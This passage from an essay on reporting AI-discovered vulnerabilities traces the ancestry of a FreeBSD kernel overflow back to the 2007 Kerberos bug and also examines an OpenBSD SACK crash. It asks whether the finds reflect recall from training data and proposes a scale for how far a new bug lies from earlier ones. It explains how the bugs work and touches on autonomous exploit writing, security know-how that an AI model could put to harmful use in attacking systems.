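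Anthropic had suggested that FreeBSD instead enlarge the buffer to 432 bytes, enough for the 32 bytes of header fields and the longest possible credential, which is 400 bytes. If Johnston had accepted this fix, the 2007 and 2026 patches would have looked very different, but the bugs would have had the same cause and MIT's check would still have fixed FreeBSD's bug. Comparing the text of two patches is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the old fix works on the new bug.

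The two functions match closely, but the bugs have different consequences. MIT's bug was in an ordinary program, though one that usually runs with full administrator rights and protects an organisation's login keys. FreeBSD's was in the kernel, where it exposed only systems that had loaded an optional module. People who run the software therefore can't reuse the earlier bug's severity rating and need one for their own copy.

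### The first patch and CVE-2007-4743

The Kerberos team needed two attempts to fix the 2007 bug. The patch in the original advisory, *MITKRB5-SA-2007-006* (Yu, 2007), copied the credential only if it was no longer than the whole 128-byte buffer. But the copy starts 32 bytes into the buffer, after the fixed fields, so a 128-byte credential would end at byte 160, 32 bytes past the end of the buffer.

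A day later, Yu (2007) announced the correction in *updated patch* and thanked an engineer at the University of Michigan and two at Sun for spotting the problem. He wrote that whether the remaining overflow mattered depended on the machine and on how the program had been compiled. The mistake in the patch received its own catalogue number, and CERT.dk's *CVE-2007-4743* (2007) lists the same affected versions of Kerberos for it.

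By then some distributors had shipped the first patch. Packet Storm's *CVE-2007-3999* lists a second Ubuntu update, issued within days because the first had only narrowed the vulnerability. Debian was still replacing an incomplete fix in October.

Whether the 2007 fix would also have fixed the 2026 FreeBSD bug depends on the version of the patch. The patch of 4 September 2007 would have cut the largest overflow in FreeBSD's code from 304 bytes to 32, and the patch of 5 September would have removed it. A report should identify the exact version, because a reader told only that "the 2007 patch" fixes the 2026 bug may look up the wrong one.

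A careless test could also miss the difference. If a tester tries the first patch on FreeBSD's function with a 400-byte credential, the maximum length, the patch blocks the copy and the bug seems to be fixed. But a 100-byte credential would still overflow the buffer by four bytes. The test should therefore include lengths on either side of the limit, here 96 and 97 bytes, as well as an extreme one.

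### The University of Michigan code

There is strong evidence that the two pieces of code share an ancestor, although two programmers could have made this mistake independently. Doug Rabson, a FreeBSD developer, first added RPCSEC_GSS to a library for ordinary programs. In his commit message, *Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC*, he described the code as "based on an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes and fixes of his own. FreeBSD's file history dates the commit to 6 August 2008.

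The kernel version followed on 3 November 2008, when Rabson announced support for RPCSEC_GSS in FreeBSD's NFS client and server (Rabson, 2008, *svn commit*). A neighbouring kernel file for the same protocol, *rpcsec_gss_prot.c* (Song, 2000), still carries a copyright notice from 2000 for the University of Michigan and the programmer Dug Song.

On MIT's side, the flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) traces both versions to the Michigan code of 2000. The code supports this. Both functions call the buffer "rpchdr", give it 128 bytes and introduce the next step with the comment "Reconstruct RPC header for signing (from xdr_callmsg)". In MIT's version the comment begins with "XXX", which programmers use to mark code that needs another look. Nothing required that wording or that size, so it is very unlikely that two people chose both independently.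 The eight header fields also appear in the same order in both functions, but this is weak evidence because the RPC standard prescribes the order.

MIT and FreeBSD therefore probably each took the function from Michigan, directly or through another copy. The bug was probably already in the Michigan code, since it appears in both descendants. At least one more copy existed in a separate library, librpcsecgss, which Linux distributors patched along with Kerberos in September 2007. According to the Ubuntu notice on Packet Storm's list, the first fixes for both libraries were incomplete. So distributors were already treating the two copies as having the same problem.

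This lineage may explain why FreeBSD had a bug that others had already fixed. MIT publicly fixed the same mistake in its own copy about 11 months before Rabson added the FreeBSD library and 14 months before he added the kernel version. He started from an old implementation, which evidently lacked the check. Someone who looked only for warnings issued after FreeBSD received the code would have missed the earlier warning about this mistake.

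Tenable had noticed the same mistake in MIT's copy by 2007, so the FreeBSD bug's age of 17 years is weak evidence that the mistake was hard to see. Carlini and colleagues are right that people had overlooked the bug in FreeBSD for all that time, but the 17 years measure how long nobody carried the repair over to FreeBSD.

### What Anthropic disclosed about the FreeBSD bug

Anthropic's finding record for the bug, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), documents its lineage within FreeBSD by including the email in which Carlini reported it to the maintainers. In it, he identifies the commit that introduced the bug, a9148abd9da5 of 3 November 2008, and notes that the flaw first shipped in FreeBSD 8.0. He also lists five current development and release branches in which he found the buffer unchanged. These details are in the email's text, while the record's own commit field is empty.

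Carlini also points out that the library for ordinary programs declares the same undersized buffer, and recommends fixing it at the same time. Reporting lineage in this way can help maintainers fix every copy of a bug. Johnston's patch covered both copies, and FreeBSD (2026) warned in its advisory that other software using the library could be vulnerable, although it knew of no such program in its own base system. If the email had mentioned only the kernel, the second copy might have remained vulnerable, as the photo album's caption function did after the 2019 patch.

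The record traces the code only within FreeBSD, though one more step back would have led outside the project. It contains nothing about the 2007 bug, MIT Kerberos or the University of Michigan, and neither does FreeBSD's advisory. The introducing commit it lists is correct for the kernel, but the library's copy probably arrived with the August 2008 commit, whose message mentions Michigan.

That step could have helped Carlini. In the email he writes that he is about 99% sure of the bug but uneasy, because "this feels like something that would have been caught". Someone had already caught it in another copy of the code. From the MIT advisory, he would have learned that the same flaw was real and exploitable, and FreeBSD would have had a patch that people had already corrected once. The Kerberos team's first patch mistakenly compared the credential with the full 128 bytes. Johnston's 2026 fix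 for FreeBSD avoided that mistake, though it would have been easy to repeat.

With the items proposed at the start, Anthropic could have covered the missing history in a few lines:

- Code lineage: derived from University of Michigan RPCSEC_GSS code with a copyright date of 2000. Related copies in MIT Kerberos and librpcsecgss.
- Introducing commits: 8f55a568 for the library (August 2008, probable) and a9148abd9da5 for the kernel (November 2008).
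- Shared fix: yes, with MIT's patch of 5 September 2007, from reading the code. The patch of 4 September would leave an overflow of up to 32 bytes.

### Whether a zero-day rules out recall

Carlini and colleagues reason that the discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine" because the bug can't have been in the training data. This argument holds only if nobody knew of the bug, and Anthropic doesn't always use the term that strictly. Xiao and colleagues require only that the software's maintainers did not know of it. In its announcement of Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to the model, Anthropic describes zero-days as flaws "previously unknown to the software's developers". A bug can meet these looser definitions even if a nearly identical one is widely known.

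The FreeBSD bug counts as a zero-day because its maintainers did not know about it. But the same mistake, in code from the same ancestor, has been public on MIT's website since 2007, along with the lines that fix it. A function for checking RPCSEC_GSS messages copies up to 400 bytes into a 128-byte buffer called rpchdr. Whether "the bug" was in the training data depends on whether the term means the mistake itself, which was public, or its presence in FreeBSD's file, which was apparently unknown. To exclude recall, Carlini and colleagues need the mistake itself to be new, but the label "zero-day" guarantees only that the maintainers did not know their code contained it.

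Even a model that remembered the MIT advisory word for word could not have learned from it that FreeBSD was vulnerable. Memory might have prompted the suspicion, but the model would still have had to examine FreeBSD's code, connect the two functions, notice that FreeBSD's lacked the check, and confirm that an overlong credential could reach it.

It is unclear how far the problem extends beyond this bug. Stone's counts for exploited zero-days suggest that closely related earlier bugs are common enough to matter, but they don't show that most of Anthropic's findings have one. A developer who wants to use zero-days as evidence against recall can strengthen the case by searching for earlier counterparts and reporting results with and without the bugs that have them.

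Carlini and colleagues also use zero-days to interpret their results on old bugs. They concede that the model might have drawn on earlier knowledge when it wrote exploits for Linux vulnerabilities that were already public, but they doubt it because those exploits were about as sophisticated as the ones it wrote for zero-days. This comparison supports their view only if memory did not help with the zero-days. That assumption is more plausible for writing exploits than for finding the FreeBSD bug, since an advisory such as MIT's explains a mistake but not how to attack a different system that contains it.

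### Whether public availability shows recall

The blog flyingpenguin draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the 2007 fix was in the model's training data and that the discovery was therefore "just retrieval". Rival Security makes a milder version of the claim in a post quoted on the Nexa mailing list. It notes how similar the Kerberos and FreeBSD patches are and calls the finding "combinatorial creativity", a discovery of something already within the training data.

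Both are right that the bugs are similar. But the finding would count as retrieval only if the training data included the 2007 material, the model retained enough of it to be useful, and the model drew on that memory during this search instead of working the problem out from the code.

The first of these is likely. Packet Storm alone lists 14 advisories and notices about the bug, and MIT's patch has been on the web for almost two decades. But flyingpenguin states it as fact and offers no evidence for it or for the later steps. A model is trained on an enormous amount of text and can't reproduce most of it. Even when it has retained something, it may reach the same answer without drawing on it, as a doctor who once read about a rare fracture might still diagnose one from the X-ray.

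Mythos Preview could also have found the bug by reading the code. The buffer's size, the copy and the absence of a check are all visible within a few lines of one function, and flyingpenguin itself calls the flaw a textbook stack buffer overflow. The post also emphasizes AISLE's result that eight small models detected the bug when given the relevant code. If so many models can find the mistake by reading the function, Mythos Preview didn't need to recall an earlier bug. The small models may also have been trained on text about the 2007 bug, so the result doesn't rule out recall, but it fits poorly with an argument that only recall could explain the find.

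Part of the disagreement is about what "retrieval" means. Mythos Preview certainly learned from its training data that programs should check lengths before copying, but human experts learned the same thing from books and other people's bugs, and nobody calls their findings retrieval. The criticism holds only if the model used a specific memory of the 2007 bug or of the code that contained it.

To investigate that more directly, researchers could first ask the model about CVE-2007-3999 without showing it any code, to see whether it knows the function, the buffer size and the patch. They could then run the search many times on both FreeBSD's code and a disguised version with different names, comments and sizes but the same mistake. Suppose the model found the bug in 40 of 100 runs on the original. If it also found the bug in about 40 of 100 runs on the disguised version, memory of the original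 code probably contributed little. A fall to 5 would suggest that memory contributed a lot, provided the disguise had not also made the code harder to understand.

The record of the original run would also help. If the agent had written "this resembles the Kerberos bug" before it found the flaw, that would be good evidence of recall, but the absence of such a remark wouldn't rule out recall, since a model doesn't write down everything that influences it. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor flyingpenguin quotes the run, so it would be fair to report that a close public counterpart existed and that its influence is unknown.

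### Carlini's reply

Carlini answered some of the criticism in emails, which are public only through flyingpenguin's updates to its post. He confirmed that he had used Mythos Preview, whereas FreeBSD's advisory had credited him "using Claude" without specifying the model. He also said that he had adapted his existing search software from Linux to FreeBSD, and that the model had used it to find the bug, which it ranked as the most severe. According to flyingpenguin's summary, he objected that the exploit was the showcase, since the launch post covers the FreeBSD bug in its section on exploitation rather than the one on finding vulnerabilities.

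The layout of the post supports him. Its three detailed examples of finding bugs are OpenBSD, FFmpeg and a program for running virtual machines, and FreeBSD comes later. Cheng and colleagues, including Carlini, also wrote in May that the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks concerned them most in testing. If the exploit was the achievement, the 2007 advisory matters less. MIT had received a working demonstration of its own bug but believed that nobody was circulating it, and an attack on the Kerberos server would not have worked unchanged against FreeBSD's kernel.

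But Carlini and colleagues also used the FreeBSD case to make a claim about discovery. They wrote that the model had "fully autonomously identified" the bug as well as exploited it, and concluded that models can search even files that people would skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before". Someone had checked this function, in the Kerberos copy. The lesson about scale may well be right, since it took a search through hundreds of files to notice that FreeBSD had never received the repair, but it would have been more precise if they had mentioned the 2007 bug.

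The claim about the exploit needs its own comparison. flyingpenguin reports that the company Calif.io got two working exploits for the bug from the older Claude Opus 4.6 in about four hours, three days after FreeBSD's advisory. Carlini and colleagues mention work of this kind by an outside company and reply that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance, while Mythos Preview did not. That dispute is about how much help each model had in building an attack, so readers can't settle it with the history of the Michigan code. A finding record that covers both a bug and an exploit should therefore state the bug's lineage and, separately, what was new about the exploit.

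## Reporting the nearest prior bug: how to search and what a blank result means

People who use an AI to find bugs know which seed they supplied, but they have to search for the nearest prior bug, sometimes through decades of records from several projects. Anthropic's history of the FreeBSD bug covered only FreeBSD, but the closest earlier bug was just outside it, in Kerberos. Reporters are less likely to leave such gaps if they search in a fixed order, and they can write down where they looked so that readers can see any that remain.

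### Where to look

It makes sense to start at the bug itself and work outwards.

| Step | Where to look | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History of the same function and file | Earlier fixes to this code, including incomplete ones | The same mistake in other files |
| 2 | The project's other fixes and advisories | Repeats of the mistake elsewhere in the program | Fixes with vague descriptions |
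| 3 | Forks and sibling implementations | Copied bugs, and repairs that nobody carried over | Relatives that nobody knows about |
| 4 | Other software for the same protocol or file format | Mistakes that the standard makes easy | Mistakes that come from one program's design |
| 5 | Similar root causes in any software | Repeats of a general pattern | Bugs that people described in different words |

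For the photo album's caption bug, the first step is enough, because the title function is in the same file and its 2019 fix is in that file's history. The first step is also worth doing because an old fix in the same function may have left part of the problem behind. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

Searching the history of a single file is manageable. One public copy of the history of tcp_input.c, where OpenBSD handles incoming internet traffic, lists 426 changes. A programmer could skim the commit messages in a day, though some would be false leads. In December 2024, for example, a developer corrected a comparison between signed and unsigned numbers in that file. The error sounds like the SACK bug described below, but it concerned the size of the chunks in which the system sends data.

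Sibling implementations are easy to forget because each project keeps its own records. NetBSD, an operating system related to FreeBSD and OpenBSD, limited the length of a queue in response to CVE-2018-6922. It made the change in July 2024 or later, according to its log, and the log message links to the earlier FreeBSD commit that set a similar limit. Anyone who searched only NetBSD's history before that change would have missed FreeBSD's fix.

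Some engineers already write up this kind of search. A 2026 bug report to FreeBSD about rejected connection resets has a "PRIOR ART" section that lists two OpenBSD commits from 2005 and 2006 by author and date, quotes a commit message and names the file. A finding record could use the same format.

The last two steps return a growing number of weak matches. Programs that implement the same protocol can have bugs in the same feature without sharing a mistake, and thousands of bugs share a general pattern such as a missing length check. A reporter has to decide when to stop, and the OpenBSD case shows that it is easy to stop too early.

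### The OpenBSD SACK bug

TCP is the protocol that delivers most internet data in order. The sender numbers every byte, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. With selective acknowledgement (SACK), the receiver can also report blocks of data that arrived after a gap. OpenBSD keeps a list of holes, the ranges the receiver has not yet acknowledged, and updates it whenever a new SACK block arrives. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the code checked that the end of a block lay within the data OpenBSD had sent but never checked the start.

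This matters because TCP's byte numbers go back to zero after about four billion, as the hours on a clock go back to one after twelve. The program decides which of two numbers comes first by checking which way round the dial is shorter. Suppose a hole starts at 1:00 and the latest acknowledged data ends at 2:00. A block that starts at 7:30 counts as earlier than 1:00, because moving forward from 7:30 to 1:00 takes only five and a half hours. It also counts as later than 2:00, because moving forward from 2:00 to 7:30 takes five and a half hours too.

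Genuine blocks never lie that far away, but OpenBSD accepted one that did. It could then treat the only hole in the list as already covered, delete it, and try to attach a new hole to the deleted one. When this happened, the kernel wrote through a null pointer and crashed.

OpenBSD (2026) fixed this with two changes to tcp_sack_option(). The function now ignores a block that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte, and it attaches a new hole only if there is a last hole to attach it to. The fix is three lines of code, according to heise's *OpenBSD 7.9*.

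### The predecessors that forum users proposed

In *SN 1074 Notes*, a forum user named Badrod wondered whether similar SACK bugs might have helped lead Mythos Preview to the OpenBSD bug. A search turned up three Linux bugs from 2019, CVE-2019-11477, 11478 and 11479, and Badrod asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare them with the OpenBSD one. Claude answered that the Linux bugs were overflow problems in SACK handling, with a different mechanism. When Badrod asked for something closer, Claude named CVE-2019-8460, an OpenBSD bug in the same function, as "the closest historical parallel". It concluded that the combination of mistakes in the new bug appeared to be "genuinely novel".

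OpenBSD's own patches support only part of this answer. Check Point Research, which reported CVE-2019-8460, does place the bug in tcp_sack_option(). An attacker could make the list of holes very long, so that each new hole took more work to insert. OpenBSD (2019) fixed this by setting a limit of 128 holes per connection and adding two checks that stop when the list reaches it.

The two bugs therefore share a function and a data structure but little else. The 2019 bug occurs when the list is too long, and the 2026 bug occurs when it has just become empty, so a limit of 128 could not have prevented the 2026 crash. The 2019 patch did change code very close to the faulty line. It added a check directly below a comment that the last hole is "not NULL", meaning that it exists, which the 2026 bug showed to be false.

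The Linux bugs are even further away. They affect the same TCP feature and involve an overflow, but they are in a different program, and neither of OpenBSD's 2026 changes addresses the kind of problem Claude described. They belong in the report as results of the fourth step, marked as weak matches.

### An older and closer bug

OpenBSD's older records contain a better candidate for the nearest prior bug. On 30 March 2005, OpenBSD published an erratum, a notice of a fix to a released version, about bugs that could exhaust memory or let TCP segments with "invalid SACK options" crash the system. The 2026 erratum also describes TCP packets with "invalid SACK options" that could crash the kernel.

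The wording alone would be weak evidence, but the 2005 patch changed the same function and fixed a similar mistake. It made OpenBSD ignore SACK data unless the packet's main acknowledgement number lay between the oldest unacknowledged byte and the newest byte sent. It also replaced several ordinary comparisons with ones that work when the numbers wrap around. So OpenBSD's developers had seen in 2005 that an out-of-range number in a SACK packet could cause trouble, but they didn't add a range check for the start of each block until 21 years later.

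The 2005 patch also capped the total number of holes at 32,768, which helps show how the 2019 bug relates to the 2005 erratum. Check Point Research mentions a cap of that size and says it still allowed lists long enough to slow the machine down. The 2019 bug follows from the part of the erratum about memory, while the 2026 bug resembles the part about crashes.

FreeBSD's history adds two more candidates for the nearest prior bug. When FreeBSD gained SACK in June 2004, Saab (2004), in *cvs commit*, noted that the code for tracking holes came from OpenBSD. Any mistake in that code since OpenBSD added SACK in 1998 was probably copied too. A year later, Saab (2005), in *cvs commit*, described a rewrite of FreeBSD's tcp_sack_option() that went through the list once instead of several times. The rewrite removed an inefficiency much like the one Check Point Research reported in OpenBSD 14 years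 later.

In June 2005 FreeBSD users hit crashes in the rewritten function. Demizu (2005), in *Another panic in tcp_sack_option()*, traced them to code that assumed there were holes left to examine, and offered a temporary patch that checked for this. The symptom is close to OpenBSD's, but Demizu suspected a different cause, in which FreeBSD let a packet change the list before rejecting the packet. He also mentions that FreeBSD processed only SACK blocks that started after the oldest unacknowledged byte, which is nearly the condition OpenBSD added in 2026.

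By April 2006, FreeBSD's developers had recorded in a commit message that certain bad values in SACK blocks could corrupt the list of holes, and that they had made the checks more robust. This could be the nearest prior bug. The message doesn't list the bad values, so a reporter would have to read the change and try it on OpenBSD's function.

| Candidate | What went wrong | Repair | Would it fix the 2026 bug? |
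|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, 2005 (CVE-2005-0960) | Missing range check, unsafe comparisons, no cap on holes | Checked the acknowledgement number, replaced comparisons, added a cap | No, it leaves the start of the block unchecked |
| FreeBSD, June 2005 | Code assumed that a hole remained | Checked that one did | Not directly, but the 2026 patch includes a similar check |
| FreeBSD, by April 2006 | Bad block values corrupted the list | Stricter checks | Possibly, needs testing |
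| OpenBSD, 2019 (CVE-2019-8460) | List could grow too long | Limit of 128 holes | No |
| Linux, 2019 (three CVEs) | Overflow problems with a different mechanism | Separate code | No corresponding function |

On this evidence, the 2005 OpenBSD bug is the nearest one with a public advisory, and the 2006 FreeBSD change may be nearer. The 2026 bug is not a simple copy of any of these earlier cases, because finding it required noticing that a block's start could count as both too early and too late, and no early record describes that. But "genuinely novel" overstates the difference, because the bug is a missing range check in a function where developers had added a neighbouring range check after an earlier crash.

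Claude's answer was useful because it found a real bug in the right function, but it wrongly treated the first good match as the closest one. The 2005 bug is harder to find from a database because its entry, CIRCL's *cve-2005-0960* (2005), lists only "multiple vulnerabilities in the SACK functionality" that cause memory exhaustion or a crash, and gives the weakness label as "Other". A reader has to follow the link to the erratum and then read the patch to learn about the range check.

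### Automated similarity search

A large project can have thousands of old fixes, so a reporter will want software to pick out the likely matches. Park and Yun divide the established tools for variant analysis into those that match code patterns or signatures, those that measure how similar two pieces of code are, and those that compare slices (the parts of a program that affect a particular value) or traces (the parts that run in a particular case).

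Code-clone detection is the simplest form of similarity search. It reduces functions to a standard form, for instance by ignoring spacing and variable names, and looks for near matches. It should work well on the Kerberos and FreeBSD functions, which even share a comment. A patch signature is more selective because it records both what the old code contained and what the fix added. A program matches if it has the vulnerable lines and lacks the fix, which helps to distinguish unfixed copies from fixed ones.

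Both methods work poorly when programmers made the same mistake in different code. Park and Yun's example is the two V8 compilers that each stored a count in a field that was too small. One packed the count together with other data, the other gave it its own field, and attackers would reach the two bugs through different languages, JavaScript and WebAssembly. Park and Yun argue that a pattern broad enough to match both bugs would produce too many false alarms, while a precise pattern for one would miss the other.

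Embedding search compares meaning instead of structure. A language model converts each bug description or function into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and the software returns the texts whose lists are closest to the new bug's. This can connect two bugs that share no code, but the result depends on the text. The description of CVE-2005-0960 is so vague that the software could match "SACK" and "crash" but not the missing range check. The search would probably work better with the patch or a written account of the root cause.

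AFuzz similarly records each suspicion with its location in the code and, before following up a new one, checks whether it has already investigated something similar there. It does this to save money, but a reporter could use the same kind of comparison to match a finding against old fixes. Park and Yun also note that bugs with similar causes tend to cluster in time because they often come out of the same audit or testing campaign, so after one good match it is worth reading the fixes from the surrounding months.

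Readers need to know how often such a tool succeeds. The standard measures are precision, the share of returned matches that are real, and recall, the share of real matches that the tool returns. Recall matters more for a blank result, but it is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of related bugs. A score from a test set of copied functions would also be too high, since copies are easier to find. Lbath and colleagues raise a similar concern about benchmarks with curated targets, whose scores do not establish what a system achieves on real software.

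A reporter can roughly estimate a search tool's recall by testing it on known pairs of related bugs. If the tool puts the right earlier bug among its first ten results for 14 of 20 pairs, its recall on that set is 70%. The set should include both copied code, such as the Kerberos pair, and separately written code, such as the V8 pair. Recall should be reported separately for each kind, because one overall figure might not show that a tool finds every copy and nothing else.

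### Which cutoff date to use

A search for prior bugs also needs an end date, and the right one depends on what the reader wants to know:

- The training cutoff is the date at which the model's training data ends. A search up to this date shows which bugs the model could have remembered.
- The run date is when the system found the bug. A search up to this date shows what anyone could have looked up at the time, including an agent with internet access.
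- The publication date is when the developer announces the finding. A search up to this date shows readers the closest bug known by then.

A search up to the model's training cutoff can give a different result from a search up to the run date. One of the two V8 bugs, CVE-2025-10892, has a 2025 number. If a model whose training data ended in 2024 had found the other bug in 2026, a search up to the training cutoff would have missed CVE-2025-10892, and a search up to the run date would have found it. Both results would be correct. The first would be evidence against recall, and the second would show that a close relative was already public.

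A search up to the publication date can return the fix for the bug being reported. bluhm (2026), in *OpenBSD Errata*, announced the SACK patch on 20 March 2026, and Carlini and colleagues described the bug on 7 April. A reporter should leave out the finding's own patch and advisory, and anything written about them. The date of a fix can also be ambiguous. For the SACK patch, the announcement's title is dated 21 March, the change itself 19 March and the erratum in the patch file 25 March.

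The simplest solution is to search up to publication and give the date each earlier bug became public. Readers can then apply whichever cutoff suits their question. The choice of cutoff makes little difference for the OpenBSD bug, since every candidate dates from 2019 or earlier.

### What "none found" means

A blank result depends on how common close predecessors are and how good the search was. Suppose a share *b* of all findings has a close public predecessor, and the search finds such a predecessor with probability *r* when there is one. If the search comes back blank, the chance that it missed one is

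*b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *b*).

If *b* is 40%, close to Stone's count of variants among the exploited zero-days of 2022, and a search finds 70% of predecessors, the chance that a predecessor exists after a blank result is 0.12 / 0.72, or about 17%. If the search finds only 30%, the chance is 0.28 / 0.88, or about 32%, not much below the initial 40%. Stone's figure may not apply to AI findings, but the calculation shows why "none found" means little without an account of the search.

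The entry should therefore name the sources. For a bug in the photo album's printing code, it could read: "We found none as of 5 October 2026. We searched the full history of the printing file, all of the project's advisories, the slide-show program's fixes since 2015, and CVE entries that mention printing and image size. We did not search other photo programs or private bug trackers." Another researcher could repeat this search or start with the sources it left out.

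Naming the sources matters especially because many fixes never reach a vulnerability database. A CVE entry exists only if somebody requests a number, and maintainers often fix a crash without treating it, or recognising it, as a security problem. These fixes appear only in the code history. The 2006 FreeBSD commit message, for example, describes bad values corrupting the list of holes, wording that a CVE search for crashes or attacks could easily miss.

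A search can miss an earlier bug even when its fix is public. OpenBSD labels many of its errata "security fix" or "reliability fix", and it put both the 2005 and the 2026 SACK bugs under reliability, although an attacker could use either to crash a machine remotely. A reporter who read only the security fixes would have missed both. The 2026 patch file also gives no CVE number. If nobody has assigned one since, a researcher who later finds the same mistake in another system could search the CVE list and miss the 2026 bug, even though it was widely publicised.

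### When the nearest prior bug is the same bug

Sometimes the search finds the bug itself, because someone else reported or fixed it first. Researchers call this a collision.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck looked for collisions in Anthropic's public list of findings. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he points to several entries where a patch appears to have come out before Anthropic reported the vulnerability to the maintainer. He suggests that the maintainers may have found and fixed these bugs themselves, or that other researchers may have found them first. As an example of the second, he cites a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. He says AISLE discovered the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

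A collision can happen without the model copying anyone. Anthropic checks its findings before sending them out, so weeks can pass between the run and the report. If the patch appeared during those weeks, the model found the bug independently and Anthropic was slower to report it. If the patch appeared before the run, the system was probably searching an outdated copy of the program, or the maintainers had not yet included the fix in a release. The model could have learned about the bug in training only if a patch or public report appeared before the training cutoff. If a record gives the report date but not the run date, readers can't tell which of these happened.

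Collisions are likely to become more common. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Garrity calculates that at its early pace Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its roughly 23,000 candidate findings. At the older rediscovery rate, a bug that waited that long would have about a 13% chance of being found by someone else. The chance is probably higher now that several AI systems search the same popular projects.

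For a collision, the nearest-prior-bug entry can read "Same bug, first reported by another finder", followed by that finder's name, the dates of both reports, the date of the run and the commit that fixed the bug. The developer should not count the finding among the vulnerabilities that maintainers learned about from the model, but can still count it as evidence of what the model can do if the run came before any public trace of the bug.

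## Reporting a distance grade

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. If each came with a seed statement, a code lineage and a list of earlier bugs, nobody would read it all. A distance grade reduces that material to a single digit, so readers can count findings, compare developers and choose the few bugs whose full history they want to read.

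A reader also can't tell from the digit which earlier bug the grader had in mind, how widely they searched or why they chose one level over the next. The grade therefore belongs beside the other entries and can't replace them.

### Published scales for similar jobs

There appears to be no published scale for measuring how far apart two software bugs are. But researchers have built scales for similar tasks, and some of their design choices would carry over to bugs.

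*NoveltyScope* (2026), which presents an AI assistant for judging research papers, uses five levels. At level 1, everything in an idea already exists in earlier work. Level 2 is a minor variation, level 3 may combine known approaches or apply them in a new context, and level 4 introduces new aspects. Most bugs would fall into the lower levels, because nearly every bug is a familiar mistake in a new place. The photo album's caption bug would be a 1 or a 2, and the FreeBSD bug could arguably be a 1, 2 or 3. The definition of level 5 also mentions opening up new research directions, which is separate from distance, because a bug unlike any earlier one may not lead to new research.

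*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a ten-point score for how novel a language model's failure is relative to existing benchmarks and public reports. Expert annotators score severity separately. That separation is worth adopting, because a severe bug may still be a copy of an old one. But ten levels need nine boundaries, and it is hard to think of nine that two people would draw in the same place for bugs.

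*COMPASS* (2026) is closer to the subject. It sorts the relations between patches for the same vulnerability into six types, with names such as "Mirror" and "Fixing-of-Fixing". MIT's corrected Kerberos patch, which repaired the previous day's patch, would presumably be a "Fixing-of-Fixing". The types are not ordered from near to far, and they relate patches for one vulnerability, whereas a distance grade has to compare two different vulnerabilities. However, the method used to evaluate the types would transfer well. The researchers asked 20 experienced developers whether they were understandable, useful in practice and complete.

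A computer could also grade distance by comparing the text of two patches, for example by their Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) reports that fixes for the same underlying logic in different branches of a project generally have large Levenshtein distances. But a patch that introduces a bug often closely resembles the patch that later repairs it, because both change the same lines. A grade based on text would therefore rate some fixes for the same logic as distant and unrelated mistakes as close.

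An AI agent could compare meaning instead. *InnoGym* (2025) tests an agent that rates the distance between two technical methods from 0 to 100. The agent rated cosmetic changes at almost zero, and in three research fields it agreed with human experts about which of two methods was further from a reference method. It agreed less well about how much further. For neural radiance fields, a technique for building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, the agent's distances were 50 and 54, while the experts' were 42 and 67. If the same held for bugs, an agent could help rank candidates for the nearest prior bug, but people would still have to check the level.

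### An illustrative scale for bugs

None of these scales fits, so the one below is only an illustration. No developer uses it, and nobody has tested it.

| Grade | Relation to the earlier bug | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same bug | Somebody had already reported or fixed this bug in this code |
| 1 | Copied code with a shared fix | The code has a common origin, and the earlier patch would remove the new bug |
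| 2 | Same flawed pattern in different code | The earlier root cause also describes the new bug, but grade 1 does not apply |
| 3 | Same component, different root cause | Both bugs are in the same part of the program, but the mistakes differ |
| 4 | No related prior bug found | A documented search found nothing at grades 0 to 3 |

A grader starts at 0 and stops at the first level that fits. Each boundary between levels needs a rule, because two careful graders could otherwise read the same table differently.

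Reports can borrow a published test for grade 0. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave models the files that contain six bugs linked to Mythos Preview and checked whether the models found them again. They counted a report as a match only if it identified the location, the root cause, the input an attacker controls and a plausible impact. Two of the bugs are in the same FFmpeg file. In one, the program miscounts the room left in a list, and in the other it keeps using stale memory. When a model was supposed to find the memory bug but reported the miscounting bug, David and Gervais recorded a real finding but not a match. The distance between these two bugs is grade 3 on the scale above.

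Grade 1 requires both copied code and a shared fix. If only one applies, the grade is usually 2. Independent programs with the same mistake get a 2, even if they share a fix. Grade 2 therefore covers quite different relations, which a reader can tell apart only by checking the lineage and shared-fix entries.

The word "pattern" also needs a limit, because almost any two bugs share a pattern if it is described abstractly enough. The SQLite and FFmpeg bugs both involve a special marker made from the number −1. SQLite treated its marker as an ordinary column number, while FFmpeg treated an ordinary slice number as its marker. Someone could call both "marker confusion" and award a 2. A stricter rule is that the description of the earlier root cause must fit the new bug with only the names changed, and that the same kind of repair must work. The two bugs fail this rule because SQLite's code needs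 to treat −1 as a special case, while FFmpeg's needs a different marker or a limit on its counter.

"Component" is harder to define. A grader could use the project's own division into modules and name the module, so that nobody can apply the term to something as large as half an operating system.

### Two grades for each finding

Every finding needs one grade for seed distance and another for prior-bug distance. A seed distance of 4 means that the system had a seed but the seed was unrelated to the finding. If the system had no seed, the right entry is "no seed", because a 4 would suggest that it had received a hint and moved far beyond it.

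The seed distance and prior-bug distance are more informative together than either is alone. Suppose a developer supplies the photo album's 2019 commit and the system finds a bug in the login code that is unrelated to the title bug. The seed distance is 4. If the login bug is a copy of one fixed years ago in the slide-show program, the prior-bug distance is 1. Publishing only the seed distance would mislead readers, even though the 4 is correct.

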